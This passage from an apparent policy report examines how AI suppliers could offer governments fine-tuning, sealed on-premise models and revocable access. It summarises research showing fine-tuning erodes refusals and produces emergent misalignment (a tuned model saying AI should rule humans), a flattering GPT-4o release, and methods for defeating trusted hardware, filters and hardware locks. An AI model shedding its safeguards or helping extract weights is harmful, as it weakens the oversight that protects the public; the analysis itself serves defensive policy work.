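Google, by contrast, is expanding its fine-tuning options. It released previews of supervised tuning for two Gemini models around June and of reinforcement fine-tuning around September, then made supervised tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November.

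| Supplier | Models | Kind of tuning | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Supervised, preference-based | Active existing customers only; new jobs end on 6 January 2027 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | Supervised, with images | The same |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | Reinforcement | Shutdown scheduled for 23 October 2026 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Fine-tuning for existing customers | New training promised only until the end of September 2026; tuned versions retire on 31 March 2027 |
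| Microsoft | GPT-5 | Reinforcement | "Gated" general availability, announced in May 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Supervised | Generally available |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Supervised | In preview since about June 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Gemini | Reinforcement | In preview since about September 2026 |

None of the named models is its developer's strongest. By November Google was selling Gemini 4 Carbon as its frontier model, and it did not announce any tuning in its launch notes for the Gemini 4 family. OpenAI was recommending GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models as replacements for the models its customers had tuned. So a recipient may have to choose between using the best model unmodified and adapting an older or smaller one.

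A good prompt can narrow this gap. OpenAI advises giving a model clear instructions, relevant context and a few sample answers before trying fine-tuning, and recent models accept very long prompts. Gemini 4 Carbon can take about a million tokens of input and output together, so 500 examples of 1,000 tokens each would fit into a single request, but 50,000 would not. The recipient would pay to process the examples with each request, although Google can reuse some of the work when successive prompts begin with the same text. For a small set of examples, the newest model with a long prompt may well perform better than an older model with an adapter.

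State agreements could set better terms. OpenAI's notice applies to its self-service platform, and a government could ask a supplier to tune a newer model for it under a private contract. But a treaty that promised only "the commercially available fine-tuning service" would have left its recipient with very little at OpenAI by the end of 2026.

### What happens when the base model retires

An adapter works only with the model version it was trained on. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and its tuned versions to shut down on 23 October 2026, along with tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. Tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini follow on 14 January 2027. OpenAI allows new fine-tuning jobs on GPT-4.1 through 5 January 2027, so a customer could lose a tuned model nine days after starting the job.

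OpenAI gave notice of the January shutdown on 14 October 2026, three months ahead. Its stated policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. Even six months is short for a hospital system that has to retrain a model, test it again and perhaps get regulatory approval. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity that keeps a retired model running. A large recipient could ask for that before signing.

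A second host can keep a tuned model available a little longer. Microsoft plans to keep tuned versions of GPT-4o running until 31 March 2027, about eleven weeks longer than OpenAI. It invited OpenAI's customers to bring over their training data, but they had to tune the model again even though both companies host the same one.

Losing a tuned model is therefore worse than losing an ordinary hosted one. Customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 could switch to an older Claude model the same day. A ministry that loses its tuned model has to rebuild the customisation elsewhere, and can do so quickly only if it has kept its examples and tests in its own files. Tests kept on the supplier's platform may also have to be moved if the supplier closes it. OpenAI, for example, scheduled the shutdown of its platform for testing model outputs for 30 November 2026 and told customers to move to another tool.

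Recipients should also check whether a tuned model comes with the same guarantees as the standard service. In December 2025, Google Cloud excluded supervised tuning from its service-level guarantees, which cover matters such as uptime.

### Harmless training data can weaken safeguards

Suppliers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and later training can partly undo this. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*. They used OpenAI's own service to tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on each of two ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers, Alpaca and Dolly, and then gave it harmful requests. The share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. When they tuned a small Llama 2 model on Alpaca using their own machines, the share rose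 from 0.3% to 16.1%.

A customer can make a model less safe through fine-tuning without intending to. One plausible explanation is that refusing is a habit the model learned late in training, and thousands of examples in which it always helps can weaken that habit. Qi and colleagues found that mixing examples of safe behaviour into the data reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated ones. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. When asked a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the tuned model said things like AI should rule over humans, or gave harmful advice, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o never did. When the researchers changed the examples so that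 the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant it was supposed to be, as well as how to write insecure code.

These experiments used models that OpenAI has since retired or is about to retire, so the percentages shouldn't be applied directly to Gemini 3.8 Flash or GPT-5. But Casper and colleagues list several later studies in which fine-tuning still brought out harmful behaviour, some of them through suppliers' fine-tuning services. They conclude that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers of downloadable models can only hope to make this laborious.

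Tuning could also make a model better at a dangerous task, as well as more willing to help with it. Reinforcement fine-tuning is meant to make a model succeed regularly at tasks it used to complete only occasionally, and a grader can reward a harmful skill as easily as a useful one. The supplier has more control over the tuned model than over a downloaded one because the tuned model stays on the supplier's servers. However, the recipient can still copy its outputs, and working attack software is dangerous even if the recipient never obtains the weights.

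### How suppliers defend a tuned model

Screening the training data catches obvious abuse, but researchers have shown that customers can evade it. It also does little to prevent the accidental damage that Qi and colleagues found, because the ordinary datasets they used had no harmful content to remove.

Testing the finished model instead can catch both deliberate and accidental damage. OpenAI tests models made with reinforcement fine-tuning in thirteen categories, including hate, self-harm, violence, sexual content and instructions for illegal acts. If a model fails too many tests in one category, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which category it failed. OpenAI runs similar tests on the version it saves when a customer pauses a job, so customers can't avoid the final test by stopping early.

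None of the thirteen categories deals specifically with biological weapons or hacking, although the one on illegal acts would cover part of both. The categories also measure what a model will write, not how capable it has become. If a state customer tunes a strong model on scientific or security work, the supplier would want to repeat at least some of the dangerous-capability tests it ran on the original.

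The supplier can also filter requests and answers with a separate classifier, as Anthropic does for Fable 5. Fine-tuning the main model doesn't change the classifier, so it may still block answers that the tuned model no longer refuses to give. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who holds a model's weights can switch such filters off, so this protection depends on the supplier continuing to host the model.

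Vetting customers can compensate for some of the weaknesses in the automatic checks. A supplier can require identification, limit tuning to approved organisations, and close accounts that misuse the service. Suppliers already vary access by customer for ordinary hosted use. Google offers versions of its Gemini 4 models for defensive cybersecurity only to organisations on an approved list, and its cloud has a similar verification programme for Anthropic's Claude models. A supplier could likewise let a national cybersecurity agency tune a model with looser filters while applying the standard filters to the education ministry.

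When the customer is a government, though, the supplier may know it well but know nothing about the thousands of officials who use the model. One official's misuse could then lead the supplier to cut off the whole ministry. In November 2026 Google introduced a partial remedy by letting organisations that pass Gemini on to many users attach an anonymous identifier to each request. Google can then trace a violation to one user, which helps it avoid acting against everyone on the account. The ministry can keep the list that matches identifiers to names, but it has to be willing to act when Google reports an identifier.

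## Can a model run on the recipient's premises without the recipient getting its weights?

It can, and suppliers have sold such systems since 2025. Current technology is good at stopping people who try to copy the weights through software. It is much less reliable against a government that has skilled engineers, plenty of time and the machine in its own building.

Google was the first to let customers run a leading closed model on their own premises. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* noted that Anthropic and OpenAI did not support this for their latest models at the time. On 2 December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced that customers could run both companies' models in their own data centres.

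### How the weights stay hidden

Encrypting stored weights is routine, but today's chips cannot calculate with encrypted weights at a useful speed. The recipient's machine therefore has to decrypt the weights to run the model, without letting the recipient read them.

The usual answer is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. Even the operating system and an administrator with full privileges cannot access it. The industry calls this approach confidential computing. A sealed deployment uses it in five steps.

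1. The supplier encrypts the weights and sends the file to the site. Anyone there can copy the file, but it is useless without the key.
2. The machine starts a trusted execution environment and loads the approved software into it, including the program that runs the model. The processor computes a fingerprint of this software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a private key unique to that chip. This is the attestation. It includes a random number that the key server has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old attestation. The GPUs provide attestations of their own.
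4. The key server checks the signatures against the chipmakers' certificates, and the fingerprint against the supplier's list of approved software. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this protected area can open.
5. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected area, which extends to the GPUs, and starts answering requests.

If an administrator at a ministry changes the software to save the decrypted weights to a disk, the altered program will have a different fingerprint, so the key server will not send it the key. If the administrator instead waits until the approved program is running and tries to read its memory from outside, the processor blocks the attempt.

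Attestation proves which software is running, but not that it is free of mistakes. If the approved program has a flaw that lets a crafted request read its memory, the key server will still approve the program. Suppliers therefore have good reason to keep the program small and to accept only a narrow range of requests.

The protection can also benefit the recipient. Google Cloud describes a design in which the user's application encrypts each prompt so that only the server inside the protected area can read it. NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs in many of these systems, promises customers that nobody else can view their prompts and promises model owners protection against tampering. But the customer has to trust the approved software, and the supplier may not let the customer inspect it. A cautious ministry could ask for an independent auditor to examine the code and confirm its fingerprint, or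 it could disconnect the system from the network.

### What changes without an outside connection

An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks, so it cannot contact a remote key server when it starts. The supplier can instead send a courier with the key, or install a key server on site inside a tamper-resistant device like those banks use. Using a courier lets the supplier control every restart, but the recipient may wait days after a power cut. A local key server lets the recipient restart the model without the supplier, but it puts the encrypted weights and the means of decrypting them in the same building and gives an attacker another device to break into.

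The checks also go out of date. When researchers find a flaw in a chip, a connected key server can withhold keys from machines that lack the fix. A key server inside an isolated site will keep releasing keys to them until someone brings it a new list. The supplier also won't know that a machine has been behaving oddly until the next visit, unless the recipient reports it.

A sealed server can strictly protect a model without a network connection. Cirrascale, an American cloud company, offers one that runs Google's Gemini. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, says in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the model exists only in memory that empties when the power goes off. If someone violates the server's protections, the server shuts down and records the violation, and the customer must send it back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

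The server connects briefly to Google over a private line to receive a new version of Gemini. If the customer forbids even that, Cirrascale wipes the old server and delivers another with the new model installed. Driggers did not explain how a permanently disconnected server recovers its model after a power cut. A hospital or defence ministry would want to know before buying one, since a system that loses its model when the power fails may be less dependable than a hosted service.

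### Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud that runs outside Google's own data centres. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two forms. The air-gapped form runs on hardware that Google supplies. In the connected form, Google manages the software on the customer's own hardware. Google already supported Gemini on the air-gapped form, and in April 2026 it released its latest Gemini Flash models in preview on the connected form.

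Cirrascale offers a third arrangement, a server that Dell builds with eight Nvidia GPUs and that either Cirrascale or the customer owns. Driggers said the deployment was "completely outside of Google".

The system is meant to hide the weights from whoever runs the machine. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the platform supports confidential computing on its CPUs and GPUs, and NVIDIA credits this feature of its Blackwell chips with helping to make on-premise Gemini possible. Sambi does not say who holds the keys. Google probably does, since Cirrascale's server has to connect to Google to load a new model. The most detailed claims about tampering come from Driggers, who sells the product and cited no outside test.

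### Claude and OpenAI models in AWS AI Factories

AWS keeps more control over its machines. It installs and fully manages each AI Factory, a dedicated computing system in the customer's data centre. Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) reports that the customer provides only space and electricity. Installation normally takes three to six months after the customer has prepared the site, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

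The customers can use Claude's Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Fable models. Anthropic agreed to this partly because of Nitro v7, Amazon's new hardware for isolating jobs from one another, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in UA.News' *AWS cloud service to allow running Claude model in data centers*. AWS said of an earlier service, run in its own data centres for US government work, that no operator could access prompts, answers or weights during inference. The claims about AI Factories focus on the customer's data, but Amazon also said it met Anthropic's security requirements.

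The weights stay out of the customer's hands partly because its staff do not run the machines. The protection also depends on a connection to one of AWS's ordinary cloud regions, through which AWS manages the system and updates its software. Prompts and answers stay on site. This arrangement may satisfy Akbank, a Turkish bank that has to follow strict local rules on where its data and systems are and was considering the service in December. It would do less for Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, if Petrobras were worried about an American order to suspend access, because AWS would have to obey such an order, as Anthropic did in June.

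### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, runs an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer, Venado. OpenAI said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models there for three national laboratories to share. According to a Vox passage quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed guards delivered the weights of the model, o3, in locked metal briefcases in May 2025.

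By late August, Venado was on a classified network. The laboratory runs the hardware, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) does not state who holds the keys or whether the chips hide the weights from its staff. Venado's GPUs belong to a generation that supports confidential computing, but the feature may not be switched on. OpenAI may be relying mainly on its contract and on the laboratory's own security, including guarded buildings and vetted staff.

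Those protections make sense when the recipient is a weapons laboratory in the supplier's own country, subject to the same courts. They would not work well with a foreign ministry, because if it broke the contract, the supplier would have to rely on the ministry's own government to enforce it.

Los Alamos also shows how quickly an installed model can age. The laboratory announced o3 on 28 August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. The scientists still valued the older model, and one staff member told Vox he was surprised by how fast people came to depend on it. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) describes the model as having access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons data, which the laboratory could hardly have sent to an ordinary hosted service.

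### Microsoft's disconnected cloud

Microsoft sells a version of its cloud that works with no outside connection, and in February 2026 it added large AI models. Customers run the models on their own hardware with a tool called Foundry Local (Phillips, 2026, *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*). The software that manages the system also runs on site, whereas AWS manages its AI Factories from outside. Microsoft helps with installation and updates, and initially offered large models only to "qualified customers".

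This gives the customer more independence than an AI Factory, but it is weak evidence that anyone can hide weights. Phillips names none of the models and does not discuss keys or any protection against the operator. If the models are all open, there are no secret weights to protect, and if some are closed, Microsoft could be using confidential computing, a contract or both.

| Deployment | Who runs the hardware? | Who holds the keys? | What protects the weights from the site's operator? |
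|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Varies: Google supplies the air-gapped machines; customers or Cirrascale may own others | Not stated; probably Google | Confidential computing, according to the companies |
| Claude and OpenAI models in AI Factories | AWS, in the customer's building | Not stated; probably AWS | AWS's isolation hardware and its control of operations |
| o3 at Los Alamos | The laboratory | Not stated | Not stated; possibly only contract and site security |
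| Large models on Foundry Local | The customer | Not stated | Not stated; open models would need no protection |

### Open models need no seal

An agency that uses open weights can skip most of this machinery. In June 2026 the American software company Palantir began offering US agencies a system that runs NVIDIA's open Nemotron models on isolated networks. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights.

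If a thief copies the original Nemotron model, the supplier loses nothing, since anyone can download it. The agency may still want to guard its own trained version, which could reveal something about the data used to train it. But because the agency runs the machine and the secret is its own, ordinary security is enough, and it does not need hardware designed to keep out its own administrators.

A sealed closed model is therefore worth the trouble only if it is noticeably better than the best open one. Its advantage may be small. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* ranked China's Kimi K3 fourth on a widely used index of AI models in mid-July 2026, behind Claude Fable 5 and two configurations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A government that distrusts Chinese models, or needs a skill where open models still lag, would benefit more from the sealed option than that ranking suggests.

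### What the protection costs in speed

Confidential computing slows language models only slightly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared the speed of several models with the protection on and off. The slowdown was below 7% for most typical requests and close to zero for the larger models and longer texts. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and colleagues, 2025) reports that an H100, a Hopper GPU, produced 4–8% less text per second with the protection on.

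The slowdown is small because the GPU calculates at almost its normal speed once the data are inside it. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data that move between the main processor and the GPU. A language model's weights are transferred once, when the model loads, and afterwards only text has to move. A prompt of 1,000 tokens takes up about four kilobytes, compared with about a terabyte for a trillion-parameter model.

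These figures don't apply directly to the largest models, which need many GPUs that constantly exchange intermediate results. Protecting the links between GPUs can slow the model further, depending on the chips. Nvidia designed Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, to encrypt this traffic with little loss of speed.

The recipient may notice the change of hardware more than the encryption. Google normally runs Gemini on its own TPU chips, but Cirrascale's server uses Nvidia's. In Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026), Driggers conceded that the server would not match a TPU's performance, though he considered its performance more than adequate. A dedicated server also sits partly idle at night, whereas a hosted service can use its spare capacity for other customers.

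### The owner of the machine as the attacker

Chipmakers designed confidential computing mainly for the cloud, where a customer wants to keep its data from the company that runs the servers. That company could physically attack its own machines, but it would risk its whole business. A state that receives a sealed frontier model also controls the building and its guards, but it may value the model's weights far more than its reputation as a customer.

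In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang and colleagues showed that someone with physical access to a modern server can extract secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, using equipment costing under $1,000. The keys let them forge attestations, including ones that undermined Nvidia's protection for GPUs. With a convincing forgery, an attacker can pass off an ordinary computer as a sealed one, and the key server may send it the key to the weights. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind.

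Suppliers can make such an attack harder by putting the machine in a case that detects opening, posting their own guards, installing cameras or inspecting the site without warning. Cirrascale's automatic shutdown is a similar measure. These measures help most against an attacker with only one chance and little time. But a state can buy the same commercial chips and practise on them first, and it needs to succeed only once.

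The supplier could also limit the damage from theft by choosing which models to install. A model whose theft would only embarrass the supplier can go to many more sites than one that could help with biological weapons. The supplier might also require the machine to connect regularly, so that a missed connection would alert it to an attack. However, if the weights have already been copied by then, the supplier can only prepare for the consequences.

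### Which attackers could a site withstand?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, is the usual yardstick for protecting weights. It describes 38 ways to steal them and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
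| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A well-run sealed site should protect the weights well against outsiders at the lower levels. A criminal who steals an administrator's password might be able to download the weights from an ordinary data centre, but at a sealed site the password would not decrypt them. RAND recommends confidential computing for this reason.

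An insider with access to the machine room is much more dangerous. The *TEE.fail* equipment cost no more than the budget RAND assumes for an amateur attacker, though the researchers were far more skilled than amateurs. A site aiming for SL3 would need to stop a single disloyal technician from spending time alone with a server. It could require two people in the room, one of them chosen by the supplier.

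Another country's intelligence agency might try to steal the weights from the recipient. Every new site adds to the supplier's risk, because the agency can target the weakest one. RAND advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely watched systems, and a supplier that ships sealed machines to twenty countries is doing nearly the opposite. It might accept that risk if all twenty sites met its own standard, but it would have to keep inspecting them.

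RAND's security levels are least suited to describing protection against the recipient's own government. Particularly for the lower levels, RAND assumes an attacker who starts with no access to the organisation, whereas the recipient already has the machine in its own building. A military data centre could therefore protect weights very well from criminals and foreign spies but poorly from the military that runs it. An agreement should state separate security levels for outsiders and for the host, because a single level would hide this difference.

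No public evidence shows that any current sealed system would withstand a determined host state. RAND concluded in 2024 that developers could not yet reach SL5 and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. It also called for new hardware that would hold weights securely and permit only inference. Today's confidential GPUs are a step towards such hardware, but they are general-purpose chips with a protected mode.

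Later company policies also make only modest claims about resisting states. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it did not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in 2025, uses RAND's levels to recommend stronger protection for more dangerous models. A developer that does not claim it can protect weights from a hostile state in its own offices has little basis for promising to protect them on hardware that the state holds.

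RAND also proposed limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. At one megabit per second, a terabyte would take about 93 days to transfer, but the connection could still carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text per second. This is a cheap and effective defence against someone stealing the weights over a network, but it doesn't protect against a thief who opens the machine.

### What each side gives up

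The most dependable benefit for the recipient is that its data stays on its own premises. The Atlantic Council essay cites a January 2026 court order that made OpenAI hand over twenty million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it. OpenAI could produce them because they were on its servers. If a foreign ministry runs a model on its own premises and the supplier never receives its prompts, a court cannot get them from the supplier.

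An air-gapped model would have kept working through the June suspension of Fable 5, unless its key had an expiry date. A connected AI Factory would probably have lost service, though it would still have protected its owner's data. Even an air-gapped machine will eventually need spare parts, and the supplier may need an export licence to send a new model.

The supplier can no longer see how people use the model, so it has to ship its filters with the weights, inside the attested software. Gigazine's *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始、自社のデータセンター内で最先端AIを実行可能に* (2026) reports that the automatic safety checks for Claude run inside the customer's data centre, and that any stored data stay there. Unlike a holder of open weights, the recipient cannot simply switch these filters off, because removing one would change the software's fingerprint and the machine would not receive its key.

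But a filter is less effective when nobody at the supplier reads its alarms. On a hosted service, the supplier can notice that one user has tried two hundred versions of a forbidden request, or that the same trick has appeared in five countries, and close the accounts. At an isolated site, the user can keep trying. The sealed software could lock users out after repeated attempts, though it would sometimes lock out a biologist or security engineer doing legitimate work. The recipient could appoint its own officers to review the alarms, but this works only if the recipient's government is not behind the misuse.

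As a compromise, the machine could report how many requests each filter blocked without revealing the prompts, and sign the report so that nobody at the site could alter it undetected. An air-gapped site could hand over the report when it receives an update. The supplier would learn that something was wrong, but would need the recipient's permission to investigate.

Isolation also makes it harder to detect whether a recipient is distilling the model from its answers. The supplier has to build any limit on requests into the sealed software in advance, and a limit low enough to prevent distillation might also be too low for a ministry with thousands of ordinary users.

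Updating a model that runs on the recipient's premises requires the recipient's cooperation. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored an earlier version for everyone, which Casper and colleagues cite as an example of what a closed model's developer can do. An isolated site would have kept the bad version until somebody brought a replacement. But it could also have declined the stricter classifier that Fable 5's users got in July, and so avoided the extra false alarms. Suppliers will therefore want contracts that make urgent safety updates compulsory, and recipients will want "urgent" defined narrowly.

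A sealed machine could also let the recipient fine-tune the model. NVIDIA says that on-premise Gemini will protect the customer's fine-tuning data as well as its prompts. This would be an advantage over a hosted tuning service, because the recipient would not have to send its best examples to the supplier. But the supplier would have to put its checks on training data and its tests of the tuned model inside the sealed system too, and rely on them without seeing the results.

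## Can a model be made to stop working when permission ends?

A sealed machine may keep the weights secret and still run for years after the supplier wants it to stop. Engineers have proposed four ways to make a model depend on continuing permission: keep some of its layers on the supplier's servers, lock it to particular chips, run it in encrypted form, or issue licences that expire. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from small models or from designs that have not been built.

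Withdrawing a model can mean that the supplier stops sending new versions, stops the model from running on hardware the supplier knows about, or tries to recall every copy, including any made in secret. The supplier can't take back a copied file, so recalling every copy has to mean making them all useless.

A supplier can withhold new versions of a model without any special technology. This puts some pressure on a recipient that wants an up-to-date model. But if the old model can already help with an attack, withholding new ones won't change that.

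### Keeping some layers with the supplier

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token, every layer updates a long list of numbers, called the state, and passes it to the next layer. In split inference, some layers run on the recipient's hardware and the rest on the supplier's. The supplier ends access by switching off its layers.

Suppose the supplier keeps ten layers from the middle of a model whose state is 8,192 two-byte numbers. For each token, the recipient's machine runs the early layers, sends the supplier a state of about 16 kilobytes, gets another one back, and runs the last layers. It can't start the next token until this one is finished. If the round trip takes 100 milliseconds, the model can't generate more than ten tokens a second, however fast the chips are. Only about 160 kilobytes a second travel in each direction, so a faster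 connection would help only if it shortened the round trip. If the supplier kept two separate groups of layers, each token would need two round trips, and the limit would fall to five tokens a second.

Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, measured how fast a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model runs when split between two GPUs. The first two and last two layers ran on a local GPU, and the other 28 ran on a rented one. Round trips of 80–100 milliseconds allowed about 8–11 tokens a second. Cunningham then had the system guess several tokens ahead and check the guesses in one trip, but this produced only 1.2 to 1.3 tokens per trip on average. Ten tokens a second is fast enough for someone reading a chatbot's reply, but generating 10,000 tokens of code at that speed would take about 17 minutes.

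Cunningham wanted to hide a user's prompts from the company renting out the GPU. An attacker on the company's side could still recover about 59% of the tokens when two early layers ran locally, and about 35% when eight did. He assumed that the company didn't have the weights of the local layers. A supplier that trained the whole model does have them, so it would probably recover more tokens unless the recipient has fine-tuned those layers.

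The supplier's main worry is that the recipient will rebuild the layers it withholds. The recipient sees exactly what goes into those layers and what comes out, and can train a replacement on those pairs. At ten tokens a second, a single user would collect 864,000 pairs a day. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part of a model. It is not well understood how the difficulty changes with the model's size, the share that is hidden and the position of the split, so the supplier can't reliably judge how many layers to withhold. Withholding more should make reconstruction harder, but a supplier that keeps nine-tenths of the layers is running something close to an ordinary hosted service.

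*SLIP* (2024) proposes splitting the weights inside certain critical layers instead of withholding whole layers. A cryptographic protocol prevents the exchanged numbers from revealing the withheld part. The protection depends on the hypothesis that every large language model can be split safely this way. The paper offers evidence for this hypothesis but no general proof. Even if it is right, the recipient could train a copy on the model's answers.

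### Locking a model to named chips

Hardware locking is meant to make a copied model useless on any chip the supplier hasn't authorised. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) tested soft locks, which make a model slow or inaccurate on the wrong chip, and hard locks, which make it fail completely.

A soft lock exploits differences between chips. For example, some chips run faster when many of a model's weights are zero, and some support number formats that others lack. The supplier fine-tunes the model to be accurate in the form that suits the authorised chip and inaccurate in another form. In one test, a small image classifier kept its 93% accuracy in the authorised form but fell to about 10% in the other, no better than guessing among ten categories.

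Attackers have several ways around a soft lock. At one setting, about five passes through the training data restored most of the lost accuracy, although two other settings resisted this better. Adding random noise to the weights sometimes recovered much of it too. An attacker can also leave the lock in place and imitate the authorised chip in software. When Clifford and colleagues did this with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, it ran at roughly half speed, which an attacker could offset by using twice as many chips.

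A hard lock scrambles the weights with a key derived from the chip. One version derives the key from the number of clock cycles the chip takes to add numbers repeatedly. This gives at most 2^20 possible keys, about a million, which is few enough for an attacker to try them all. It also can't tell some products apart, because two different Nvidia GPUs gave the same count. A stronger version uses the pattern a chip's memory cells form when they start up, which can identify an individual chip and supply a key too long to guess.

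Clifford and colleagues tested their methods for scrambling weights on a small image classifier. They say that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own, and they don't try to stop an attacker who has physical access to the authorised chip. The recipient has that access, and the chip has to unscramble the weights to run the model. A hardware lock therefore protects better against a thief who copies the file from the recipient than against the recipient.

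The lock doesn't expire either, so a locked model keeps running for as long as its chips last. If the model is locked to individual chips, the supplier gains some leverage when one breaks, because the replacement needs a new locked copy. Casper and colleagues doubt that hardware locking will be useful outside niche applications, partly because it needs specialised, secure hardware that some developers couldn't afford.

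### Running the model in encrypted form

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the result is encrypted too. If a supplier encrypted a model's weights this way, the recipient could run the model on any machine, and a stolen copy would be useless without the key.

Each request would still need the supplier's help. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which only the supplier can encrypt the questions that go into the model. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which only the model's owner can decrypt the answers. The supplier could end access at once in either version by declining to help. But in these basic forms, the supplier would also see the questions or answers, which the recipient may have wanted to keep private by running the model itself.

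The main obstacle is speed. Casper and colleagues say existing tools are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and Mistral Large 4 has a trillion, at least 10,000 times as many.

Researchers have run somewhat larger models, but slowly. *Cerium* (2025) reports a test with Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Processing an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens took 370 seconds on one H100 GPU, about 12,000 times as long as the 0.03 seconds it took without encryption. Eight H100s took 62 seconds. By November 2026, You, Yang and colleagues had cut the time on eight H100s to 25.3 seconds, using a different method of encrypted calculation (*TurboFHE*, 2026). If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need about 53 minutes on the same GPUs to process a prompt the length of a short paragraph, before generating any output.

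These systems encrypt the prompt but leave the weights readable, because they are meant to hide a user's text from a cloud company. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly that its system doesn't protect the weights. Encrypting the weights too would be slower still, because the computer would constantly have to multiply one encrypted number by another, which *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) identifies as especially slow.

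Memory would also be a problem. The weights of Llama 3 8B would have filled 112 terabytes once prepared for encrypted calculation. The *Cerium* software reduced this to 982 gigabytes by exploiting repeated patterns in the prepared weights, but encrypting the weights would probably hide those patterns.

### Licences that run out on the chip

A model with an expiring licence stops running unless somebody renews the licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how AI chips could enforce this. The design is mainly meant to make smuggled chips useless and prevent unregulated frontier training, but it could also control chips that run a shared model.

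1. A regulator signs a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles.
2. The chip checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence names this chip, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
3. The chip counts down the allowed cycles as it works.
4. When the count reaches zero, the chip looks for another licence and halts if it finds none.

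Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under six days at two billion cycles a second. Counting cycles avoids relying on a date that the recipient could set back. The chip's owner could store several licences in advance, and request them by email if the chip has no network connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds the gentler option of running the chip at reduced capacity after the licence expires.

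This design is untested. Petrie estimated that manufacturers could add it to existing chips within a year by updating the chips' firmware, the built-in software that controls them. Nvidia's H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. An attacker might try to install older firmware that doesn't check licences, reuse a licence, steal the regulator's signing key or tamper with the circuits that count cycles. Petrie proposes defences against each attack but accepts that physical attacks could defeat the firmware version.

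He expects such attacks to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That difficulty helps somewhat to prevent frontier training, but running a model takes far fewer chips. Mistral's examples run Large 4 on eight GPUs, so a state might have to compromise only eight.

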